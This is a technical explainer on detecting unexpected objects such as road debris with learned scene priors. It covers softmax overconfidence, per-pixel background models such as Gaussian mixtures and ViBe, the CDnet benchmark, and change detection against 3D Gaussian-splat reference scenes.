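# Detecting unexpected objects with learned scene priors

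## Unexpected objects, known classes and scene priors

Unexpected-object detection is the task of finding objects in camera images that a vision system has no basis for predicting, such as a suitcase left in a station hall, a pallet in a warehouse aisle or a mattress on a motorway. Nobody can list all such objects in advance, so a detector cannot learn each one individually. Instead, the system stores or learns what a scene normally contains and looks like, called the scene prior, and flags whatever the prior does not account for. Fixed surveillance cameras, robots that return to the same rooms and automated cars all use versions of this method, which differ mainly in where the prior comes from.

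The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) estimates that debris was involved in about 53,000 police-reported crashes and 72 deaths a year in the United States from 2018 through 2023. The researchers read 901 crash reports from Michigan, determined how many really involved debris, and scaled the national figures accordingly. The report lists mattresses among the fallen cargo. Nearly half of the deaths occurred in crashes where a driver first avoided an object, mostly by swerving. An automated car could also crash by swerving around a harmless object, such as a sheet of plastic.

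Developers of a detector first choose a kind of prior and build it. The detector then scores how far each part of a new image departs from the prior, and turns those scores into objects on which the system acts. The step from scores to objects was at issue in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Developers also need to update the prior as scenes change and defend it against attackers who may try to fool it. Finally, tests have to show that the whole chain finds real objects.

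### A fixed list of classes

A segmentation network is a neural network that assigns a class to every pixel of an image. Researchers studying road scenes often train these networks on Cityscapes, a collection of street images from 50 cities, mainly in Germany. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) defined 30 classes for annotation and dropped the rare ones from the evaluation, which left 19: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain, sky, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. These are the known classes of most road detectors, and they don't include objects such as a mattress.

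Annotators could mark an unclear region as "void". Training skips void pixels, so the network receives no correction there whatever it predicts, and it does not learn void as a twentieth class meaning "unknown".

The final step of the network then forces a choice. As Zhao, Li and Guo (2025), in *From Pixel to Mask*, set out, the network produces one number per known class for each pixel, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and converts them into probabilities. The usual conversion is the softmax:

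$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, so a pixel on an unexpected object, such as a mattress, has to be assigned to one of them. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets 67%. Multiplying the logits by five, to 10, 5 and 0, raises this to 99.3%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 0, −5 and −10 also give 99.3%, although the evidence for every class is weaker.

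*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gave a mathematical reason why the gaps between logits might be large for an object unlike any in the training data. It applies to networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive values and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and inside each region the logits are linear functions of the input. An input that moves far enough from the training data in a straight line eventually stays in one region. There the gaps between logits almost always grow with distance, and as they grow, the softmax pushes the top probability towards 100%.

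The proof does not fully apply to photographs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that pixel values are bounded, so no image can be arbitrarily far away. I would read the theorem as removing one reason for optimism.

A network's confidence does not fall just because an object is unfamiliar. How confident it is about a mattress, for example, has to be measured. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a road benchmark of the same name, describes closed-set networks as unable to output "none of the known categories" and prone to overconfidence on unseen objects.

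Vision-language models, which learn from images and captions on the internet, can compare a picture with any list of words the user supplies. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) showed in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that this list is still a closed set. They ran six such classifiers on 50,000 photographs twice, once with all 1,000 class names on the list and once with the correct name removed, so that every answer in the second round had to be wrong. They then tried to separate right answers from wrong ones with a confidence cut-off. When the cut-off kept 95% of the right answers, about half of all the answers it kept were wrong. For CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, their counts imply that the cut-off removed less than a third of the errors. Adding more and more names to the list made performance worse.

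Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may sort better. But the newer ones still pick the best match from a list, so they will pick something on it unless their builders add a way to reject every option.

### Three questions about one mattress

"Detecting anomalies" on a road can mean finding objects of unknown classes, obstacles of any class, or changes since the last observation. When the known classes are the 19 in Cityscapes, these three definitions readily give different results.

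| Situation | Unknown class? | Obstacle in the lane? | Changed since the last visit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress that fell an hour ago | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tree that fell across the road overnight | No (vegetation) | Yes | Yes |
| Statue on the verge, there for years | Yes | No | No |
| Fresh patch of asphalt | No (road) | No | Yes |

These differences are easy to miss because papers define "anomaly" differently. Chan and colleagues use it for an object that fits none of the training classes, which excludes a car in a novel colour. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, use it for rare instances of known classes, such as an atypical vehicle, and call unknown classes "out-of-distribution". Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, would call the fallen tree an obstacle rather than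 an anomaly, because it belongs to a familiar class but is in an odd position.

Some datasets also confuse unexpected objects with unknown classes. LostAndFound, a 2016 set of German road scenes with lost cargo, labels children and bicycles as anomalies although Cityscapes contains both. A test for unknown classes that used these labels would penalise a network for correctly recognising a child. Chan and colleagues filtered those images out and set up separate tests for unknown classes and for obstacles. They did this for practical reasons: the line between a car, a van and a rickshaw is fuzzy, and a car needs a clear road regardless of what is blocking it. Change detection is a separate research task. *GS-Pool* (2026) and *From Pixels to Primitives* (2026) address it for scenes represented as 3D Gaussian splats, which are reconstructions made of many small coloured blobs.

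Now put the mattress in the right-hand lane. A camera on a gantry has watched that lane for weeks, and its software holds a statistical description of each pixel when nothing new is present. The mattress pixels do not fit. If the operator has outlined the lane in the picture, a misfit that stays put inside the outline indicates an obstacle, of whatever class. (A puddle can produce the same signal.)

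Suppose an inspection robot recorded a road last Tuesday, and someone has since left a mattress there. When the robot compares its new view with the stored scene, it finds a low, pale block where the road used to be flat. It can tell from this comparison that something has changed, but not what the block is. If the mattress had already been there on Tuesday, the robot would find no difference.

The car has never been on this road, so it has no earlier view to compare with the current one. It can use only what its network learned from other streets, which can at most indicate that these pixels fit none of the 19 classes.

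### Three kinds of prior

The camera's prior is a background model, a running statistical description of each pixel or region in a fixed view. Pixels that don't fit the model are treated as foreground. The model requires a stationary camera and enough footage without the object. It contains no class names, and it misses objects that match the road in colour. A mattress that lies on the road long enough may also become part of the background model, which is called absorption.

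Per-pixel expectations of this sort fail when the camera moves. In a control experiment, Cordts and colleagues predicted the same map for every test image, giving each pixel position its most frequent class in the training images. The map's overlap with the true labels (shared area divided by combined area, averaged over classes) was about 10%. Even copying the labels from the training image whose labels best matched a coarse version of the test image's true labels gave only 21%.

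A robot returning to a place can compare what it sees with a reference scene, which is a map, image set or 3D reconstruction from an earlier visit. The robot has to know its position precisely, or every edge in the picture will look like a change. Within the mapped area, this prior can reveal a familiar object in a new place, which a list of known classes cannot. The prior is no use outside that area, and the robot will treat everything that was present on the earlier visit as normal.

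The car relies on a model learned from many places, which is the only kind of prior that works on a first visit. Learning such a model takes a lot of data. Fine annotation of 5,000 Cityscapes images took more than an hour and a half per image on average. A learned model can still miss an unfamiliar object that resembles a familiar one. It can also correctly label the fallen tree as vegetation but raise no alarm. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, note that a known object in an odd position behaves like an unknown one only if the model depends on location, since only the object's position is unusual.

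Schmidt and colleagues also conclude that an object is unexpected only relative to a particular prior. Mattresses, for example, stop being unexpected once they are included in the training data. One earlier scheme lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, but according to the same paper, the cars that BMW and Daimler license to drive themselves under limited conditions operate only in traffic jams.

### New objects and new conditions

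Domain shift can also make a scene depart from a learned prior. It is a change in weather, light, place or sensor that alters how known things look without adding a new kind of object. Cityscapes, for example, was deliberately recorded without heavy rain or snow, so a snow-covered street is unlike any image in the dataset even when it contains no unexpected objects.

Schmidt and colleagues express the distinction in terms of probability under the training data. Here, $x$ is the whole image, $x_{\text{patch}}$ is part of it and $y$ is the label.

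- For a new object, $P(y) \approx 0$ and $P(x_{\text{patch}}) \approx 0$, while $P(x) > 0$. The label and the patch are foreign, and the image as a whole is not.
- For domain shift, $P(x) \approx 0$ while $P(y) > 0$. The whole image is foreign, and its contents have familiar names.

The new-object formula should be read loosely, because a whole image cannot be more probable than a patch of it. It means that the general look of the scene stays familiar. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, using the terms semantic shift and covariate shift.

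Real cases can involve both an uncertain object class and an unfamiliar scene, as with a rickshaw on an Indian street. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection across domains, adds contextual shift (changes in layout, object scale and crowding) to the causes and stresses that they interact. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) shows the consequences.

*Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* compares methods trained on German streets using footage from India. All of them mark many ordinary areas as obstacles, and even more at night. The evidence is a set of example pictures rather than a count, but as expected, the detectors mistake unfamiliar surroundings for unfamiliar objects.

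An unexpected object ahead, such as a mattress, is a reason to brake or steer, while fog is a reason to slow down or hand over control. Reporting fog as hundreds of small objects is unhelpful. Schmidt and colleagues therefore propose separate branches, one to find uncertain regions within the image and another to give the whole image a single score.

### Scores, thresholds and measures

An anomaly score is a number, given to each pixel, region or object, that rises as the input departs from the scene prior. A pixel of asphalt might score 0.1 and a pixel of mattress 0.8. The threshold is the score above which the detector flags something, so a threshold of 0.5 flags the mattress pixel but not the asphalt one. *OoDDINO* (2025) observes that score levels differ between regions, so a single threshold for the whole image either flags background or misses parts of the object.

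Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, 100 of them mattress, and at a given threshold the detector flags 160 pixels, 80 of them mattress. Recall is the share of mattress pixels that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are mattress, 80 of 160, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags by mistake, 80 of 9,900, or 0.8%. The 80 mistakes halve the precision but barely raise the false positive rate, because the image has so many ordinary pixels.

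The area under the precision-recall curve (AuPRC) averages precision over the whole range of recall, so it does not depend on one threshold. If an image's two anomalous pixels rank first and fourth by score, precision is 100% at the first and 50% at the second, and the usual stepwise calculation gives an area of 75%. Random scores give an area close to the share of anomalous pixels, which is 1% in the mattress image. Shoeb and colleagues prefer this measure for road scenes because the huge number of ordinary pixels does not inflate it.

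The false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) measures false alarms at one demanding setting, where the threshold is low enough for the detector to catch 95% of the unexpected pixels. If the detector catches 95 of the 100 mattress pixels and also flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, FPR95 is 5%. A low FPR95 can still mean many false alarms. In the obstacle images of Chan and colleagues, obstacles cover 0.12% of the pixels and clear road about 39%. At 1920 by 1080 pixels, an FPR95 of 1% therefore means about 8,100 false positive pixels per image, against about 2,400 true positives.

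Papers differ in which class they treat as positive, and this changes what FPR95 measures. The positive class is anomalous pixels in the road benchmarks but familiar images in Keser and colleagues' work. Their FPR95 is therefore the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, and it is not comparable with the benchmarks' FPR95.

Domain shift can sharply reduce these scores. Chan and colleagues tested a method that models the density of features learned from Cityscapes. Its AuPRC was 61.7% on LostAndFound images, which share the lighting, cameras and region of Cityscapes. On their own obstacle images, which have varied road surfaces, it was 0.8%, not far above the AuPRC of random scores. Chan and colleagues attribute the drop to domain shift, but the obstacles also differ between the two sets, so the road surfaces may not explain all of it.

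Pixel measures also give more weight to large objects. The anomalies in the same benchmark cover between 0.5% and 40% of an image. A detector that finds every pixel of the largest anomaly and none of the smallest has a pixel recall of nearly 99% over the two.

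## Building a background model for a fixed camera

The simplest background model is one picture of the empty scene. Software subtracts it from each new frame and marks a pixel as foreground if the difference exceeds a threshold. The software can build this picture even if the scene is never empty, by taking each pixel's median value across 150 frames. The result shows any surface that was visible at that pixel in more than half of the frames.

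A single stored picture of an outdoor scene soon stops matching the scene. *A Deep Convolutional Neural Network for Background Subtraction* (Babaee, Dinh and Rigoll, 2017) lists the usual causes, which are clouds changing the light, moving leaves and water, and camera shake. These can change a pixel's value even when no new object has appeared. For example, a pixel under a tree may show sunlit asphalt in one frame and shaded asphalt in the next, and one stored value cannot describe both.

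### A mixture of Gaussians for each pixel

Stauffer and Grimson (1999), in *Adaptive background mixture models for real-time tracking*, therefore gave every pixel several typical values. Each is a Gaussian, a bell curve with a mean $\mu$, a standard deviation $\sigma$ and a weight $\omega$, which is roughly the share of recent frames that the curve accounts for. The probability of a new value $X$ is the weighted sum over the $K$ curves, where $\eta$ is the height of a bell curve at $X$:

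$$P(X)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\omega_k\,\eta(X;\mu_k,\sigma_k)$$

The model uses three to five curves per pixel. In colour video, each curve's mean has three values, for red, green and blue. The three channels share one standard deviation, which saves computing time but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

With each new frame, the software goes through these steps at every pixel:

1. It looks for a Gaussian whose mean lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the new value. That is a match.
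2. It updates the weights: $\omega_k \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\omega_k+\alpha M_k$, where $M_k$ is 1 for the matching Gaussian and 0 for the others. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how fast old frames lose influence.
3. It shifts the matching Gaussian towards the new value: $\mu \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,\mu+\rho X$ and $\sigma^2 \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,\sigma^2+\rho\,(X-\mu)^2$, with $\rho=\alpha\,\eta(X;\mu,\sigma)$. If nothing matched, it discards the least probable Gaussian and puts in a new one, centred on the new value, with a large deviation and a small weight.
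4. It ranks the Gaussians by $\omega/\sigma$ and counts down from the top until their total weight exceeds a threshold $T$. The ones it has counted are the background.

The pixel is foreground if its value matches none of the background Gaussians.

The ranking works because a fixed surface keeps returning to the same colour, so its weight builds up, and it varies little, so its deviation stays small. Passing cars differ in colour from one another, and even a car of one colour usually varies more than a still surface.

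Take one grey-scale pixel on a road, with values from 0 (black) to 255 (white) and $T = 0.7$.

| State of the pixel | Mean | Deviation | Weight | Values that match | Weight ÷ deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 100 | 6 | 0.65 | 85 to 115 | 0.108 |
| Shadow | 70 | 8 | 0.30 | 50 to 90 | 0.038 |
| Rare bright state | 220 | 20 | 0.05 | 170 to 255 | 0.003 |

Asphalt ranks first, but its weight of 0.65 is below the threshold $T = 0.7$. Adding the shadow brings the total to 0.95, so only these two states count as background. With $T = 0.6$, asphalt alone would be enough and the shadow would become foreground. With $T = 0.97$, the bright state would also count as background.

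Now a value of 140 arrives. It is 6.7 deviations from asphalt, 8.8 from shadow and 4 from the bright state, so it matches nothing and the pixel is foreground. The bright state makes way for a new Gaussian centred on 140. If the next frame also shows 140, the value will match this new Gaussian, but the pixel stays foreground because the new Gaussian has too little weight to count. (If the object never leaves, the weight keeps growing, which is how absorption begins.)

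Had the value been 230, it would have matched the bright state, and the pixel would still have been foreground.

A grey object at 112 is only two standard deviations from the asphalt mean, so it matches asphalt and the pixel counts as background. The detector misses the object, and the update then counts it as more asphalt. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the asphalt weight rises from 0.65 to 0.6535. The mean moves by only about 0.001 grey levels, because $\rho$ is tiny that far from the mean.

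Stauffer and Grimson noted that the weight, mean and variance could have separate learning rates. Power and Schoonees (2002), in *Understanding Background Mixture Models for Foreground Segmentation*, complained that the original papers gave too little information for easy replication, and published values for every parameter.

Stauffer and Grimson's method processed 11 to 13 frames a second at 160 by 120 pixels on a 1990s workstation. They ran it almost continuously for 16 months, through rain and snow. It handled gradual changes in light well, but had trouble on windy, partly cloudy days and when floodlights came on.

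### Camouflage

The miss at 112 is a case of camouflage, where the object resembles the background too closely for the model to separate the two. In the example, any grey level from 50 to 115 counts as background, which is about a quarter of the scale. Colour helps a great deal, because if the same deviations hold for red, green and blue, the two background Gaussians cover less than 0.3% of all possible colours. But a strip of tyre or a grey tarpaulin is much more likely to match asphalt than a randomly chosen colour is.

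Noise makes camouflage worse. If a poor sensor doubles the asphalt deviation to 12, the range that matches asphalt widens to between 70 and 130. But letting the range vary helps detect objects in shade. Shaded areas generally show less noise than sunlit ones, so their ranges are narrower. Stauffer and Grimson observed that with one threshold for the whole image, objects often disappear when they enter shade.

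An object the same colour as the background can still differ from it in texture or depth. SuBSENSE, a background model from 2015, compares the local texture around each pixel as well as its colour, which according to Babaee and colleagues makes camouflaged objects easier to detect. Stauffer and Grimson were looking into depth as a fourth channel, which could distinguish a mattress from a road of the same colour because the mattress stands higher.

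### ViBe: stored samples instead of curves

ViBe, which Olivier Barnich and Marc Van Droogenbroeck presented in 2009, stores a set of past values for each pixel, for example 20, instead of fitting bell curves to them. It classifies a new value as background if enough of the stored values lie within a fixed distance of it, and as foreground otherwise.

The pixel in the table might have 13 samples between 90 and 110, six between 58 and 82, and one at 220. Suppose a value counts as background if at least two samples are within 20 of it. A value of 140 is then foreground because it has no samples that close, and 230 is foreground because it has only one. The grey object at 112 is close to most of the asphalt samples, so ViBe misses it, as the mixture does.

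The two methods classify a value of 118 differently. It is three standard deviations from the asphalt mean, so the mixture marks it as foreground, but it lies within 20 of many asphalt samples, so ViBe marks it as background. A fixed distance threshold suits some pixels better than others. Babaee and colleagues describe a later variant that increases the threshold where the background varies more.

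When ViBe updates a pixel, it overwrites one of the 20 samples at random. Each sample therefore has a 95% chance of remaining after one update and a 36% chance of remaining after 20. If the software always discarded the oldest sample instead, 20 updates under a shadow would remove all the samples of the sunlit road. With random replacement, four or five of the 13 asphalt samples would typically remain, so ViBe would still classify the pixel as background when the sun returned.

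ViBe also copies the new value into the sample set of a randomly chosen neighbouring pixel. This keeps neighbouring pixels consistent and helps the model tolerate small camera movements. ViBe initially fills each pixel's set with values from around that pixel in the first frame, so it can mark foreground from the second frame on. However, a car parked in the first frame becomes part of the background, and when it drives off, the uncovered road shows up as foreground, an error researchers call a ghost.

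### Neural background subtraction

A neural network can compare the frame with the background. It takes both images as input and outputs the probability that each pixel is foreground. It learns from frames in which people have marked the foreground. A mixture of Gaussians treats each pixel on its own, but the network processes whole patches, so it can learn that a gap inside a car-shaped region is probably part of the car.

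In 2016, Braham and Van Droogenbroeck trained a network for a single scene. It took a patch of 27 by 27 pixels and classified the center pixel as foreground or background. Babaee and colleagues later trained one network for many scenes and applied a median filter to its output.

*BSUV-Net* (Tezcan, Ishwar and Konrad, 2019) presents a network designed for videos it was not trained on. The network takes the current frame and two background images, one of the empty scene and one that is the median of the last 100 frames. The median image adapts to changes in lighting. A suitcase that stands still long enough will appear in the median image, but it will still be absent from the image of the empty scene.

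Each of the three pictures also has a fourth layer beside red, green and blue. It gives a segmentation network's estimate of the probability that each pixel belongs to one of 12 foreground classes, such as person, car, box or bag. The network's other classes all count as background. This suits a camera looking for people and cars, but an object outside the 12 classes would probably get a low value in this layer and would have to be detected from its colours alone.

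*CDN-MEDAL* (Ha, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) combines neural networks with the mixture of Gaussians. The first network takes a pixel's recent values and outputs the means, variances and weights of a mixture, which the software uses to build a background image. The second network, the only one that needs hand-labelled frames, compares this image with the current frame.

### CDnet 2014 and the gap between seen and unseen videos

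Researchers commonly compare background models on CDnet 2014, a set of 53 videos. Goyette, Jodoin and colleagues (2014) presented the original 31 in *A Novel Video Dataset for Change Detection Benchmarking*. These have nearly 90,000 frames in colour and thermal infrared, and fall into six categories: baseline, dynamic background, camera jitter, shadow, intermittent object motion and thermal. Wang, Jodoin and colleagues (2014) added 22 more in *CDnet 2014*, with about 70,000 annotated frames in five new categories: bad weather, low frame rate, night, air turbulence and pan-tilt-zoom cameras. Intermittent object motion, in which things stop for a while or start to move, is closest to the problem of detecting a mattress on the road.

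The usual score is F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A detector with 50% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 0.62. The benchmark computes F1 for each category and averages the 11 results. Like AuPRC, F1 is not inflated by the many ordinary pixels. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) reports foreground shares from 0.08% to 6.9% for ten of the videos. It also argues that F1 is rarely the best score for ranking methods, so a purchase should not depend on small F1 differences between them.

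| Method | Labelled frames from the test videos in training? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FgSegNet v2, one network per video | Yes | 0.985 |
| Spacetime images, one pair of networks for all videos | Yes | 0.937 |
| BSUV-Net with semantic post-processing | No | 0.799 |
| BSUV-Net | No | 0.787 |
| SWCD, a statistical model | No | 0.758 |
| PAWCS, a statistical model | No | 0.740 |
| ViBe | No | 0.62 |
| FgSegNet v2, retrained without the test videos | No | 0.372 |

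Bouwmans, Javed and colleagues (2018) reported in *Deep Neural Network Concepts for Background Subtraction* that deep networks outperformed conventional methods by a large margin on the CDnet 2014 benchmark. But most of the leading networks had trained on some frames of each test video. FgSegNet v2, for example, was trained on 200 labelled frames of a video and tested on the rest of that video. When Tezcan and colleagues retrained it so that no video appeared in both training and testing, its F1 fell from 0.985 to 0.372, far below the scores of the statistical models. On videos with intermittent object motion, it scored 0.20, compared with 0.78 for PAWCS and 0.75 for BSUV-Net.

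Tezcan and colleagues also tested their own network with parts of its input removed. It scored 0.35 with only the current frame, and 0.72 with both background pictures added but without the extra layer of class probabilities. Most of the performance on new scenes therefore seems to depend on having a picture of the scene when it is empty or nearly so. Without one, a network must classify things as foreground from appearance alone.

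The spacetime result in the table comes from *Thinking from Another Side of the Box* (Lambert, Piérard and colleagues, 2026). The method takes the same column of pixels from each video frame and places these columns side by side in time order. A still background becomes a set of parallel streaks, and when someone puts down an object, the streak at that position changes colour from that moment on. The networks scored 0.937 overall, with the lowest results at low frame rates (0.845) and at night (0.879).

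That score again comes from videos that appeared in training. Lambert and colleagues also left one highway video completely out of training and scored 0.968 on it. This is encouraging, but one video from the baseline category is weak evidence. The method also needs some video before it can produce a result, which delays any alarm.

Methods that need no training are improving too. *Real Time Motion Detection in Video Inspired by Photonic Time Stretch* (2026) reports 0.821 on the four baseline videos for its new method, against 0.688 for MOG2, a later version of the mixture of Gaussians. BSUV-Net reached 0.969 on the same category without training on the test videos, though the two papers may have computed their scores slightly differently.

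Some newer methods build on large pretrained models. ZBS (2023) starts with a detector that covers a very wide range of object categories, and models the background as a set of objects rather than as pixels. *Instance-Level Moving Object Segmentation from a Single Image with Events* (2025) reports that its network notably improves on ZBS and BSUV-Net 2.0, especially for large movements and at night. Both of those earlier methods use a single model for all CDnet videos. Broad pretraining should help on cameras the developers have never seen. But ZBS can only flag what its detector picks out, which is a weakness when the objects are unexpected.

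### From foreground to a candidate object

A CDnet score measures how well a method marks foreground, and most foreground on a road is ordinary traffic. Suppose a mattress has fallen in view of the gantry camera. The foreground mask, the map of all foreground pixels, contains a van, its shadow, thousands of specks and the mattress, which appears as two pieces because a grey stripe across it matches the asphalt.

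Some specks of false foreground are unavoidable, because even perfectly Gaussian noise puts about 1.2% of background values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. In 1920 by 1080 greyscale video, that is about 25,000 pixels per frame. Most of them are isolated, so Stauffer and Grimson ignored groups of one or two pixels. A median filter, which gives each pixel the majority label of its surroundings, has a similar effect and also fills small holes. A much larger minimum group size would also remove distant objects.

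The software then groups touching foreground pixels into components. To join the two halves of the mattress, it can expand every region by a few pixels and then shrink it by the same amount, which closes narrow gaps. Too much expansion would merge the mattress with the van beside it.

A detector can either remove shadows or keep them as part of the foreground. A shadow dims a surface but roughly preserves the ratio between its colours, so a pixel that goes from (120, 100, 80) to (60, 50, 40) is probably in shadow, while one that goes to (60, 20, 20) probably shows a dark red object. Stauffer and Grimson chose to keep shadows. They found that on bright days, shadows and the shady sides of dark objects both appear black, and they preferred tracking an object together with its shadow to cropping or missing a dark object. CDnet labels hard shadows as background, so a detector that keeps them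 loses points on that benchmark. For debris on a road, keeping shadows seems right, at least until a classifier has examined the region.

Finally, the software runs a classifier on each component. It sets aside those recognised as cars or people and treats the rest as candidate unexpected objects, so the classifier must be able to reject every class on its list. Stauffer and Grimson separated cars from people with a single cut-off on the ratio of height to width. This rule made very few mistakes in a ten-minute test with 33 cars and 34 people, but it would have classified a mattress lying flat as a car, because the mattress is wide and low.

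Class labels can also cause errors earlier in the process. Semantic post-processing, which raised BSUV-Net's score from 0.787 to 0.799, corrects the mask with the output of a segmentation network. If that network confidently labels the mattress as road, the correction may delete the mattress from the mask. To find unexpected objects, it is safer to use labels to set aside recognised traffic than to turn foreground back into background.

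### Choosing a method

Bouwmans and Garcia-Garcia (2019) found in *Background Subtraction in Real Applications* that most working systems still used simple medians or older models such as the mixture of Gaussians and ViBe. They explained that newer methods often needed too much time and memory, and that developers in fields such as traffic monitoring did not know about the ones that were fast enough.

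The older models need few computing resources. At 1920 by 1080 pixels, five colour Gaussians per pixel take up about 207 MB if every number is stored in four bytes, and 20 colour samples per pixel for ViBe take about 124 MB. Neither method needs labelled frames. The Gaussian mixture suits scenes with repeated movement, such as swaying branches, and with noise that differs between sun and shade, but it needs some footage before its weights settle. ViBe works better when detection must start immediately or the camera shakes slightly. Its inventors patented it, so a company should check the licence before using it in a product.

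A network trained for one camera gets the highest scores and takes the longest to set up. Marking 200 frames at ten minutes each would take 33 hours, and someone may have to do it again if the camera is turned. The marked frames will also rarely contain unexpected objects, such as a mattress, so a score of 0.98 on ordinary traffic is weak evidence that the network would flag one.

For a new camera, BSUV-Net needs only a picture of the empty scene, with no labels. Tezcan and colleagues suggest making this picture from the median of several hundred frames recorded at the same time of day on different days. The network then scores 0.70 at night, when headlights keep changing the light, compared with 0.58 for SWCD and 0.42 for PAWCS. With dynamic backgrounds it scores 0.80, below the 0.89 for PAWCS, probably because the median picture is blurred where the background moves. Tezcan and colleagues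 did not design BSUV-Net for speed, and it has to run a segmentation network in addition to its own.

For a camera that must detect any kind of object, a statistical model is a sensible starting point by day, particularly near trees or water. On a road at night, a network that compares each frame with a picture of the empty scene is worth the extra effort. Both do worse when the camera moves. On CDnet's pan-tilt-zoom videos, PAWCS scores 0.46 and BSUV-Net 0.63.

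## Comparing a place with an earlier visit

A background model needs every pixel to keep showing the same spot in the scene, and on a moving robot none of them does. Chapel and Bouwmans (2020), in *Moving Objects Detection with a Moving Camera*, note that the fixed background then appears to move too, which makes it hard to separate from objects that really move. Parallax adds to the difficulty, because near things shift further across the image than distant ones. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 10 cm sideways, a box 2 m away shifts by 50 pixels and a wall 20 m away by only 5. No single shift of an old picture can line up with both. (A camera that only turns on the spot causes no parallax, so software can stitch its views into one panorama and use that as the background.)

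A robot that revisits a place therefore needs a reference scene with depth, from which software can work out what should be visible from any position. Researchers call this task scene change detection. A typical system works in five steps:

1. On the first visit, it records images and builds the reference scene.
2. On a later visit, it works out where in the reference scene the camera took each new image.
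3. It renders the reference scene from that position, which gives a picture of the old scene from the new viewpoint.
4. It compares the two pictures and gives each pixel a change score.
5. It merges the scores from several views.

### A reference scene made of blobs

Many recent systems store the reference scene with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large number of coloured, semi-transparent blobs. Each blob has a position, a shape (a soft-edged ellipsoid), an opacity and a colour that may vary with the viewing direction. To render a picture, the software projects the blobs onto the image and blends them from front to back:

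$$C=\sum_i a_i c_i,\qquad a_i=\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here, $C$ is the colour of the pixel, $c_i$ is the colour of the $i$-th blob from the front, and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. If the first blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the second 0.5, with an opaque wall behind them, the three contribute 60%, 20% and 20% of the colour. The software learns the blobs by adjusting them until the renders match photographs taken from known camera positions.

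Many arrangements of blobs can produce the same pictures, so two reconstructions of an unchanged room do not match blob for blob, even if both look right. Researchers call this mismatch "drift".

### One system from start to finish

*Learning from Automatic 3D Gaussian Splatting Edits* (Zhu and Julier, 2026) presents LEGO-SCD, which checks each image for changes as it arrives. The system matches distinctive points in the new image with points in the reference photographs, then solves for the camera position that fits most of the matches. It renders the reference scene from that position and measures how the render differs from the new image in colour and in features from SAM2, a pretrained network that outlines objects without naming them. The average of these two differences is the raw change response.

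The raw response mixes real changes with rendering errors and changes in light. Zhu and Julier train small models to tell the real changes from the rest, using examples made from the reference scene. The software copies the scene, then recolours, removes or shifts an object in the copy and renders the result. This gives a label for each changed area without human annotation. Preparing a scene this way takes about 3.6 minutes on average.

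The system then combines the evidence for each pixel as odds (a probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1):

$$\text{odds of change}=\text{prior odds}\times\text{odds from this view}\times\text{odds from earlier views}$$

The median prior probability of a change over the test scenes is 2.4%, or odds of about 0.024. With that prior, one view with 90% support for a change raises the odds to 0.22, or a probability of 18%. This is below the cut-off of 50%, so the system reports nothing. If the earlier views also give 90% support, the odds rise to 1.96 and the probability to 66%, so the system reports a change. The software picks the prior that gives the best results on the edited examples, so the prior is not an estimate of how often things change.

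Zhu and Julier tested the system mainly on PASLCD, a benchmark of five indoor and five outdoor scenes with several changes between visits. Each scene comes in two versions, one with similar lighting on both visits and one with different lighting. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true changes, divided by the area they cover together. If the two areas are the same size, a score of 0.75 means that each covers about 86% of the other.

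The full system scored 0.676, and it scored 0.604 before a final step that uses SAM2 to clean up object outlines. Removing the tuned prior lowered the 0.604 to 0.439. Removing evidence from earlier views lowered it to 0.578, so merging views helped only modestly on these sequences. Simply averaging the earlier responses gave 0.559, which is worse than ignoring them.

This design has trouble with new objects because it stores evidence on the blobs of the old scene, and a newly arrived mattress has no blobs there. The mattress hides different parts of the road from different viewpoints, so the evidence from two views can end up on different blobs. Zhu and Julier acknowledge that this limits how accurately the system can represent new objects.

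### What to compare

Colour is the simplest thing to compare. The comparison responds to almost any change, including a cloud passing over, but misses a grey tarpaulin on grey asphalt.

Features from a pretrained network describe what a patch of the image contains, and they usually change less with the lighting. They are also coarser. The DINOv3 version in *GS-Pool* produces one description per 16-by-16-pixel patch, so a distant strip of tyre may barely change that description.

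Comparing geometry can reveal the tarpaulin if it lies high enough above the road, and paint or shadows should not affect the comparison. This method misses changes that don't alter shape, such as a new warning sign on an old signboard.

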